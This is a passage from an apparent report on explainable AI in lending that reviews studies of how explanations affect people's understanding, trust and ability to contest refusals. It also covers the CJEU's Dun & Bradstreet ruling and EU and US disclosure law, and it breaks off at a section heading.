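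Publishing a model's weights could have a similar effect. An applicant who hears that anyone can download the lender's model may feel that the lender has nothing left to hide, and look no further. This is an inference, because Ostinelli and colleagues studied explanations and not the release of weights. They found that the effect depends on how much people think an explanation would help them use the algorithm. A file that only engineers can open may seem useless to most applicants, so it may reassure them less than a link labelled "How we decide". If the effect does carry over, a lender could gain a reputation for being understandable by releasing weights that no applicant has opened.

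To find out whether an explanation has worked, researchers can ask people to explain the decision in writing, in their own words, before asking how well they understand it. Given the work on explanatory depth, the ratings will probably be lower and more accurate as a result, and the written explanations will show what people got wrong.

### Whether interactive explanations do better

The interactive pages in the study by Cheng and colleagues improved tested understanding by about two and a half correct answers compared with a list of facts, and felt understanding rose too. The earlier results are harder to dismiss because explanations can improve tested understanding.

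This is good evidence for letting people try out a system, but much weaker evidence for publishing its weights. People who could change the details but not see the workings got 6.9 answers right, and adding the workings raised this only to 7.5. The lender could offer a page where people can change their details while keeping its formula secret. A fuller release, with the pass mark and the preprocessing code, could still help indirectly if a consumer group used it to build a page that the lender had declined to provide.

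People spent 10 to 12 minutes on the interactive pages, about twice as long as on the list, and the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers. The best group still got more than a third of the questions wrong. The algorithm was also a weighted sum, the simplest kind. If the effect of income depended on several other facts, trying a few values would teach people less about the rest.

The larger gap in the evidence is that all 12 questions were about what the algorithm would do. In the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted the two-fact model were among those who stayed too close to its mistakes. An interactive page could have the same drawback if people become absorbed in finding out what would get them approved. It could also help them notice mistakes, since an applicant who deletes the debt collection and sees "approved" has good reason to check that debt more closely. Cheng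 and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their study cannot show which effect occurs.

Newer studies use language models to make explanations easier to follow. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of the kind SHAP and similar methods produce. Some charts came with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. People rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale when they had the written explanation. The gain appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest among people who had seen the fewest such charts before.

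Truss and colleagues asked people only how well they felt they understood, so the text may have improved their understanding or just their confidence in it. Fluent text could easily raise confidence without improving understanding, and *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) cites a warning against confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones.

Being able to ask questions does not reliably correct a misunderstanding. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that decides whether to raise somebody's credit card limit. They gave participants three kinds of explanation: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a curve of how the score changes as one fact varies. Participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but when the researchers asked about something it did not contain, participants often invented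 an answer without noticing. For example, they took features of the curve as evidence of how important a fact was compared with others.

The participants then got a dashboard with further explanations and a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. Xuan and colleagues point out that a new explanation may answer a person's next question without correcting the earlier misunderstanding. People who do not realise they have made something up have no reason to ask about it.

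They therefore built a chatbot that looks for questions the current explanation cannot answer. When it finds one, it tells the user, explains why their conclusion does not follow, and offers an explanation that answers the question. In an online test with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support.

The applicant might see an attribution of -0.4 for income and -0.6 for the debt collection, and conclude that a raise would help less than clearing the debt. A chatbot of this kind would explain that the numbers do not show how much either change would help, then run the model to find out what would be enough to change the decision. It would not detect that the debt was somebody else's unless the applicant mentioned it.

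## Whether explanations build trust, and whether the trust is warranted

People who understand a system better do not always trust it more, although the argument for release assumes that understanding gives people warranted trust or the means to act. In Cheng and colleagues' study of an admissions algorithm, better explanations raised people's scores on tests of understanding but left their trust unchanged. Trust can also grow without understanding, for example if a refused applicant comes to trust a lender because of a letter that taught them nothing.

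### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and fairness

Researchers use the word "trust" for several different things they measure. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, distinguish perceived trustworthiness (how competent people think a system is), trust (how far they intend to depend on it), and what they then do, which is often called reliance. A system's actual trustworthiness doesn't depend on what people think of it. A lender's system, for example, is more trustworthy if it makes few mistakes and the lender corrects those it makes.

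An employee of the lender can choose how much to rely on the score, and may overrule it when the file looks odd. The score affects the applicant's loan whether or not the applicant trusts it, but the applicant can decide whether to accept a refusal, challenge it or go to another lender.

Perceived fairness is different from trust. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, take four aspects of it from psychology: whether the process was sound, whether the outcome was deserved, whether the decision-maker treated the person with respect, and whether the information given was candid and thorough. People can think a decision is just even when it goes against them. An applicant might trust the lender's prediction but find it unfair, because the lender is judging them by how other people with debt collections behaved.

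### Why more trust can be a worse result

The lender in the model card example refused 218 people, including 48 who would have repaid. It was right about the other 170. Suppose it first sends a curt letter, then replaces it with a warm and well-written one. The table shows how many people react in each way to each letter, using invented numbers.

| | Applicant accepts the refusal | Applicant challenges it |
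|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Warranted trust: 102, then 153 | Too little trust: 68, then 17 |
| The system is wrong | Too much trust: 12, then 36 | Warranted distrust: 36, then 12 |

With the warm letter, the number of people who accept the refusal rises from 114 (52%) to 189 (87%). A survey would probably show this as a large gain in trust. The lender faces 51 fewer unfounded challenges, but 24 more people accept a wrongful refusal.

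The number of people who react correctly rises from 138 to 165 with the warm letter, but this count hides the problem. It rises because most refusals are right and the warm letter makes people accept more refusals, whether right or wrong. Whether the warm letter is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If every justified challenge succeeds, the letter does more harm than good once an uncorrected wrong refusal is more than about twice as harmful as an unfounded challenge. An unfounded challenge might take an hour of somebody's time, while an uncorrected wrong refusal deprives the applicant of a loan.

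A better measure of warranted trust is the gap between how often people accept correct decisions and how often they accept wrong ones. With the curt letter, 60% of people who were rightly refused accept the decision, compared with 25% of those wrongly refused, a gap of 35 points. With the warm letter, the shares rise to 90% and 75%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. People trust the lender more after the warm letter, but their trust depends less on whether the decision is correct.

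### Opening the algorithm or explaining the decision

Few experiments have compared access to an algorithm with an explanation of its decision. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports experiments that tested whether either one made people trust a government decision more. In one scenario, an authority refused a visa application, a decision that leaves officials little discretion. The other involved suspected welfare fraud, where officials have more discretion.

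Explanation affected trust more than access did. Some of the effect extended to trust in the human official as well as in the algorithm. The results differed between the two scenarios, so they do not support a general rule about how much trust an explanation adds. Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that making an algorithm accessible is not enough to foster citizens' trust.

*A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again increased trust, but this time access mattered too, and transparency had larger effects when officials had more discretion. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Explanations have therefore increased trust in two countries, but the findings on access conflict. Differences between the countries may explain the conflict,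 though two studies are too few to establish that.

Where access raises trust, people may still have learned nothing from it. They may reason that an authority with something to hide would not open its algorithm to inspection. That is sensible if experts do inspect it, because people can then rely on the experts, as airline passengers rely on regulators. If nobody inspects it, the trust is not justified.

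If the lender's aim is trust, these results suggest that writing a letter would work better than publishing weights. They are much weaker evidence of whether either would help applicants recognise a wrongful refusal.

### Too much detail

Designers often warn that too much information lowers trust. The claim comes largely from René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), an experiment with 103 students in an online course. The students marked one another's work, and software adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or lenient markers. Some students saw only their final grade. A second group also read an explanation of how the software had calculated it, and a third group got the grade and explanation along with the original marks and the adjustments.

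Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who got a lower grade trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the original marks to the explanation lowered their trust again.

This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the 103 students were split into three groups of about 34 and the effect appeared only among those whose grade disappointed them. The extra detail may also have done what transparency is supposed to do, since students who saw that the software had turned good marks into a mediocre grade may have had a real reason to trust it less.

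Refused applicants resemble the disappointed students. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a credit-scoring study in which people trusted the system less when it refused them credit. Because this trust depends on the outcome, it falls even among people the lender was right to refuse, and it would stay high among people the lender was wrong to approve.

### How much trust explanations add

A meta-analysis of 90 studies found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. The researchers concluded that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main influence on it.

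Individual studies sometimes report much larger effects. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants decided on loan applications with the help of two AI systems, 15 cases with each. They then rated their agreement with statements about trust from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Basic | 3.51 |
| Contextual | 3.87 |
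| Interactive | 4.22 |

The participants were in the position of the lender's employees. Having an explanation at all mattered most to the novices, while experts adjusted their trust to how good each of the two systems was. A lender that gave new employees an interactive explanation might therefore gain much trust from the people least able to judge whether the system deserved it.

Explanations by language models also increase trust, at least when people judge charts. In the study by Truss and colleagues, written explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol raised average trust in a model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale (0.26 points before rounding). About 0.24 points of that increase was associated with people feeling they understood the model better. This fits the idea that people trust what they think they understand, but it cannot prove it, because the researchers varied the text,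 not the feeling of understanding.

The content of the explanations may also have raised trust. Truss and colleagues told the language model to end by describing how the chart helps real users, including any relevant improvements in accuracy. One explanation of a chart used to find faulty circuit boards ended with the statement that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader who trusts a system more after reading that is responding to a favourable fact about it as well as to a clearer description. The experiment compared charts with and without text, and did not test whether trust fell when a prediction was wrong.

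Effects on the general public seem smaller. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. Each person judged six systems from areas such as finance, health and employment. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let the systems decide. The increase came mostly from warmer attitudes towards the systems and less from changes in what people believed about them. Worries about privacy persisted.

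That division between attitudes and beliefs matters because an explanation that gives people good reason to trust a system would probably work mainly by changing what they believe about it. An explanation that mostly makes people feel better about a system works more like advertising, though they may also feel better because they reasonably think an operator willing to explain itself is less likely to be careless.

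People can also like explanations that don't change their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shifts and gives a short reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The nurses and shift planners who tried it generally liked the reasons and found the advice more useful with them. But the reasons did not significantly affect whether they accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions.

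This may be a good outcome, because experienced planners can see for themselves whether a shift has too many people, and a few words from the software should not sway them much. The same study also tested showing participants the range within which a forecast was likely to fall, which indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Participants often misread the range, and it made them less confident. Some loss of confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not when it comes from misreading the chart.

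Binns and colleagues studied perceived fairness rather than trust. They wrote cases in which an automated system decided against someone, such as by refusing a loan, and explained each decision in one of four styles, including feature attributions and counterfactuals. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles and could compare them. When they saw only one, differences between the cases obscured any effect of the explanation. A refused applicant normally gets only one explanation, so its style may matter less to them than what the decision was about.

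### Whether people follow an AI system more when it is right

To test whether trust is warranted, researchers need a system that is sometimes wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out and so needed extra support. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The researchers limited the system to 11 correct suggestions out of 15.

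When the system disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so their trust was only somewhat warranted.

The system explained its suggestions with highlighted data, a bar chart or a written text, or not at all. All three kinds of explanation gave the same information about which facts counted most. The text persuaded people most strongly, and it had very different effects on people with and without experience of AI:

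| Participants | Switched when the system was right | Switched when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| Text, with AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Text, without AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |

People without AI experience who read the text explanations followed the system about three-quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Their average trust would make them look like the biggest success in the study, but they did worst of the three rows on the gap between following the system when it was right and when it was wrong. The percentages are uncertain because only 74 people saw text explanations, and the 73.3% covers only those with no AI experience, in cases where the system was wrong and they had first been right. Spillner and colleagues also looked for these patterns only after noticing something odd in their data,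 so a new study needs to test them.

The researchers noticed that participants paid little attention to the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed it. In about 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the system's suggestion and its explanation. They spent roughly half as long when the system agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction appeared in an easy case where everyone already agreed with the system, so they had little reason to read on. A refused applicant would presumably read more carefully, because the decision is unwelcome and probably a surprise.

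Hunsicker and colleagues designed explanations that should have exposed the system's mistakes. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five facts had affected each score. For one applicant with a wrong score, the chart showed that her final school grade and English skills had lowered her score, though her CV showed above-average grades and fluent English.

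Participants noticed the wrong scores to some extent. Their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points out of 100 on average, and from the accurate ones by 15. They trusted the algorithm less when it was wrong, rating their trust at 2.53 out of 5, compared with 2.97 when it was accurate. Surprise explained this difference, because the wrong scores were further from what people had expected after reading the CVs.

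But the charts did not make people more surprised by the wrong scores. People who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, while the charts made little difference to how people treated the accurate scores. The charts also raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 and barely affected how much trust they reported. A questionnaire about trust would therefore not have detected the harm. Like Spillner and colleagues, Hunsicker and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, and they tested only one kind of chart.

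The job applicants in this scenario never see the chart, but they could still lose the job over a wrong score if the recruiter finds the chart convincing. A refused loan applicant faces the same danger when an employee reviews the refusal. The employee may see -0.6 for the debt collection on a chart and accept it as a good reason without checking whose debt it was. An explanation written to help the lender supervise its system can make employees less likely to correct the system's mistakes.

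Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined earlier experiments and found that people perform only slightly better with an AI system's suggestion and an explanation than with the suggestion alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average. If explanations increase trust without improving decisions much, people probably place some of that extra trust in suggestions that do not deserve it.

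### What people would give up for an explanation

Surveys show that people want explanations of important decisions. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated how important it was to be able to understand an AI system, even an accurate one, in a range of uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.70 among Americans and 3.68 among Britons.

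Ratings were about 1.5 points higher when the stakes were high than when they were low, and about 0.6 points higher when the system gave out something scarce. In an earlier study in the series, people cared most about a system that reviews prisoners' parole and least about one that organises photographs. A loan is both important and scarce, so applicants would probably care a good deal.

However, when Nussberger and colleagues had people choose between a system they could understand and a more accurate one, they tended to choose accuracy. This tendency was strongest when the stakes were high and when the system allocated something scarce, the same conditions that made people value explanations.

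A patient may reasonably want to know how a diagnosis came about and still prefer a correct diagnosis without an explanation to a wrong one with an explanation. But for the refused applicant, one reason the choice between accuracy and explanation is misleading is that it may not exist. A simple points system and a neural network performed about equally well on the credit records that John-Mathews tested.

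People may also misunderstand what "accurate" means. Nussberger and colleagues suggest that people treat accuracy as a sign that they will get a good outcome. Yet the lender's system could be 92% accurate whether none of its refusals were wrong or 28% were. Somebody who gives up an explanation in return for that figure might get a system that is very good at avoiding bad loans but wrongly refuses many good customers, and would lose one of the few ways to find that out.

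The survey also gives little support to publishing weights. In the first study, the researchers defined an explainable AI system as one whose decisions somebody can explain in non-technical terms, so the respondents who read that definition were asking for something like the lender's letter.

### Whether fewer appeals are a success

Trust affects whether people complain. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026). One group learned how the AI system worked, another how it reached its recommendation in the case, and a third got no explanation. Participants gave all ratings on a seven-point scale.

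| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how it worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Feeling treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations show that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them. Explanations made people less inclined to appeal, but even with an explanation, their intention to appeal stayed slightly above the middle of the scale.

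A court could reasonably count this as a success. If most rulings are right, most of the appeals it avoids would have failed. Each would have cost the losing side money, caused them months of worry, and made other people wait longer for a hearing. Someone who sees why they lost can stop fighting and move on. A court also owes people respect whether or not it reduces the number of appeals.

An argument against such explanations is that people in the experiment knew they had lost but could not tell whether the ruling was right. An explanation that makes everyone less inclined to appeal will also discourage people who should appeal, and they have the most to lose. Their appeals also help others. Idaho's budget tool had been cutting people's support for years before a few of them sued. If those few had found the state's letters reassuring, thousands of others would have gained nothing.

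The organisation that made the decision also has a conflict of interest, because it usually writes the explanation and saves money when people do not appeal. If respect accounts for most of the effect, the organisation can get the benefit by improving its tone without changing its decisions. Binns and colleagues had a similar worry about explanation styles that exploit cognitive biases to inflate people's sense of justice. They likened these styles to "nudges", which critics consider manipulative.

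The two sides disagree less about values than about which appeals explanations prevent, which the court study did not measure. If explanations mostly discourage people with hopeless cases from appealing, even a sceptic should welcome them. If they discourage everyone equally, whether they do more good than harm depends on how common wrong rulings are and how serious each one is.

The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment suggests that explanations can build unwarranted trust. People who saw the exact decision rule accepted a correct refusal about as often as people who saw a plain list of facts. But 41% of them accepted an incorrect refusal that relied too heavily on one fact, compared with 23% of those who saw the list. A fuller explanation can therefore reduce challenges almost entirely by leading people to accept incorrect refusals.

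### Trust as a goal

Lenders and governments should care about trust because distrust can do harm. Someone who distrusts every lender may never apply for a loan they would have got. Spillner's participants rejected correct advice about half the time, which would have left some students without help they needed. A lender with a good system has a legitimate interest in showing that the system is good.

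A higher trust rating does not prove that a system deserves more trust, because trust is much easier to raise than trustworthiness. In a small study by Eiband and colleagues, even empty explanations of food recommendations earned about as much trust as real ones. Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be trust in those who deserve it, not more trust in general. For a lender, this means first making fewer wrongful refusals, and then giving applicants information that lets them recognise those that remain.

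*Beyond transparency*, a paper on governments' use of algorithms, argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency both promise to empower people but leave them dependent on others. It proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise the power these systems exercise and that assign responsibility for it. An applicant who reads "without the collection, we would have approved the loan" has to trust the lender that this is true. But if the letter also names the company that reported the debt, the applicant can check the debt, which is the part that matters most, without trusting the lender. Such a letter might lower trust, which would be appropriate if the applicant never owed the money.

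A lender could find out whether the trust its letters build is warranted by checking a random sample of unchallenged refusals for mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. The check would not show which refused applicants would have repaid. In the invented example, 12 of the 114 refusals (11%) that people accepted after the curt letter were wrong, compared with 36 of 189 (19%) after the warm letter. If mistakes become more common among unchallenged refusals after a lender changes its letter, the new letter has led people to trust decisions they should have challenged.

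## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A refused applicant who distrusts the lender still needs a specific objection to the refusal. Advice about the next application often does not provide one. For our applicant, "earn 4,000 more" is accurate, but it does not show that the debt in the file belongs to somebody else, or that the lender's penalty for old debts is unfair. It may even distract the applicant from checking the file.

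### Recourse, contestation and justification

Contestation means challenging a decision already made, whereas recourse concerns the next one. Justification means giving good reasons for a decision, or for using a system to make such decisions at all. The table shows what the applicant would need for each.

| Aim | What the applicant needs to know | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Which change would be enough, and how long the rule will stay the same | A counterfactual with an expiry date |
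| Contestation, because the data is wrong | What the lender recorded about them | A copy of the file |
| Contestation, because the rule is unfair | How the rule works and what evidence supports it | The decision rule and the lender's records of past loans |
| Justification of the whole system | How often it is wrong, and for whom | Tests and audits |

The hardest ground to establish is that the rule itself is unfair. In the lender's formula, one collection lowers the score as much as earning 16,000 less, so someone with an old collection gets the same score as someone who has none and earns 16,000 less. Suppose the lender's records show that 6% of people in the first group fail to repay, compared with 12% in the second. The applicant with the old collection could then fairly call the penalty excessive, because the formula treats the two groups as equally risky although the second fails to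 repay twice as often. Neither the weights nor a refusal letter would contain these percentages.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes cooperation, in that the applicant accepts that the refusal was sound and the advice is honest. An applicant who contests a refusal assumes that something went wrong, and the lender may not want anyone to find out what. The applicant also has to find the error, whereas developers and operators have to show that the system is reliable in general.

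Huang and Grote think a review should begin once the applicant shows a serious possibility of error, even without proof. A letter from the phone company confirming that it never had such a customer would meet this standard. The lender would then rerun the application without the debt to decide whether the refusal should stand.

### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy.

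CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court and argued that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this explanation was not enough for her to understand her score.

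CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the company had already complied, although the company had provided no new information since the ruling. She went to court again, and this time the judges had to decide exactly what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her.

An expert appointed in CK's case thought she should get at least four things: the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

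The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay 10 euros a month. The court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

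The Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Its main purpose is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and must show people which of their data the company used. A company must meet this duty even if its system is complex.

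The Court ruled that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". A company therefore cannot meet its duty to explain just by handing over technical details.

The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is a kind of counterfactual explanation. "We would have approved the loan if your income had been 36,000" seems to fit the suggestion, but it would not help our applicant contest the decision.

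Other parts of the judgment make up for some of this. The explanation must still show which data the lender used, which would include the debt collection. The GDPR separately gives people the right to see their data and check that it is correct, and the right to have mistakes corrected. With a copy of the file, the applicant could spot the stranger's debt. CK could obtain the profile that the phone operator had relied on, if the company had withheld it. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why that profile differed from what it had told her.

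An Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores might contain.

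The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that national courts settle the dispute itself. CK's case therefore went back to Vienna, more than five years after she first won.

### Whether the judgment leaves helpers without material

One could object that the Court focused too much on the person and too little on those who might help her. CK may not have been able to use a formula, but a statistician could have recalculated her score from the expert's list and checked whether the company's account was true. In Idaho, experts needed the state's formulas, among other things, to show that its disability budgets were unreliable. If a company only has to give a short, plain explanation, an expert helping the person may have nothing to test.

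The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that sending a formula is not enough, but it did not rule that a company may always keep the formula secret. A lender can send a plain letter and attach the formula. If the lender claims that the formula is a trade secret, the authority or court must see the disputed information and can order the lender to disclose all or part of it. The GDPR also allows data protection authorities to demand any information they need for their work and binds their staff to secrecy, so they can check a company's explanation without publishing its model.

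Part of the objection still holds, because the judgment does not guarantee that helpers will get the formula. The Court quoted official guidelines under which companies do not necessarily have to disclose "the full algorithm". A statistician may have to wait for an authority to decide what the applicant can see, and might get too little to recalculate the score. Few people would spend years on such a dispute over a phone contract. A company must also describe what it "actually applied", but if no authority has time to check, nobody will know whether the description is accurate.

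With very simple models, there is almost no conflict between giving people an explanation they can understand and giving them one they can check, because the Court objected to "complex" formulas. A lender whose formula has only three numbers could send it with a short letter.

The GDPR right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how the Court had already interpreted this condition broadly in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. An agency's score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. But if the lender's staff refused the applicant under their own rule about people in the first year of a job, the applicant might not be able to use this right.

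### What other laws require

The EU's AI Act requires different information for different readers. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), providers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, must prepare technical documentation covering matters such as the system's design and parameters. They must also write instructions for the organisations that use the system. Article 86 requires those organisations to give affected people "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

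It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them. For systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The National Law Review confirms that the delay includes credit assessment. Until then, a lender could argue that Article 86 does not apply because none of its systems is classified as high-risk.

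Górski thinks Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The new Consumer Credit Directive provides it for loans, and member states have had to apply its rules since 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. Górski points out that automated processing only has to be "involved", so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision.

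In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give its specific principal reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. It cannot simply say the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary lets the lender name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and tell applicants they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

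| Law | What the applicant can get | Must the lender publish weights? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The data used, and an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review | No |
| US adverse-action rules | The principal reasons, the credit bureau's name and a free credit report | No |

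The American rules may be the most practical for an applicant with a stranger's debt in their file, because they direct the applicant to the bureau that holds the mistake. They are less helpful to an applicant who wants to argue that the lender's rule is unfair, since a notice can consist of a few standard phrases. The Consumer Credit Directive is better for that purpose. Górski notes that lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan, so an applicant could argue that one old debt fails this test.

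The AI Act gives some authorities, but not applicants, access to a high-risk system's source code. It treats public weights as a sign of transparency for general-purpose models, but its provision on the right to an explanation does not mention weights.

### When a counterfactual supports a challenge

Counterfactuals have become the standard way to suggest recourse, and Wachter and colleagues also expected them to help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote argue that counterfactuals do this only in some cases, depending on what went wrong.

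Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting discrimination. If Jane, the retiree, learned that her bank would have approved the same application from a 40-year-old, she would have good grounds to demand a review. But a search for the smallest change to her application that would have led to approval might show only that she needed a slightly higher income. Huang and Grote think she should be able to rely on any counterfactual that reveals an improper reason, even if another one involves a smaller change.

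Finding that counterfactual can take many attempts. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant whom a model would still reject if he were white or if he were a man, but would accept if he were a white man. With three such characteristics and one alternative for each, there are seven combinations to test. With ten characteristics, there are 1,023. Even testing them all may not reveal the effect of Jane's age, because her pension could act as a proxy for it.

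Some people also need facts that are not in the model. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers' systems rejected him after he took personality tests. To contest the rejections, he had to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the job. Reports from earlier employers helped him show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant might not have such reports.

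A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron, which can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not fit him. The counterfactual gives him grounds to challenge the prediction, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why.

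Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show too much debt for her income. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, she can tell that hers is already lower and that the records must be wrong. If it tells her about some other change that would have led to approval, she doesn't learn about the error. It would be simpler for the bank to ask her whether its records are right.

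The same is true of our applicant, because whether the software picks income or the collection depends on how it measures distance. A lender that doesn't want to discuss its data could also choose the income counterfactual on purpose. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking", a term from earlier work.

They propose letting applicants choose the questions by submitting a limited number of altered applications and seeing the results. Suppose a lender allows ten. To find what income between 32,000 and 64,000 would be enough, an applicant can test the middle value and halve the range each time. This finds the answer to within 1,000 in five queries and leaves five for other questions. An applicant whose first query removes the debt collection learns immediately that it was decisive, but somebody who has never seen the file may not think to try this.

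Huang and Grote therefore also want case workers to help people choose questions and understand the answers. A case worker who had seen other refusals might ask about the collection straight away. The court ordered similar help for participants in Idaho.

Both proposals face objections. Applicants could use their queries to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others, so Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries. People who understand a model can also game it, and well-off people tend to be better at this. Employing case workers also costs money. Some critics add that nobody demands such detailed explanations from institutions that decide without AI. They would prefer independent bodies to test AI systems for safety, much as they test medicines.

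Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives give the individual no role. An independent test can show that a lender's system works well overall, but the applicant's file would still list a stranger's debt. Huang and Grote leave open how much society should spend to give applicants a say. Checking the data with the applicant before deciding would solve this particular problem and cost much less than queries or case workers.

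### What legal experts thought of sample explanations

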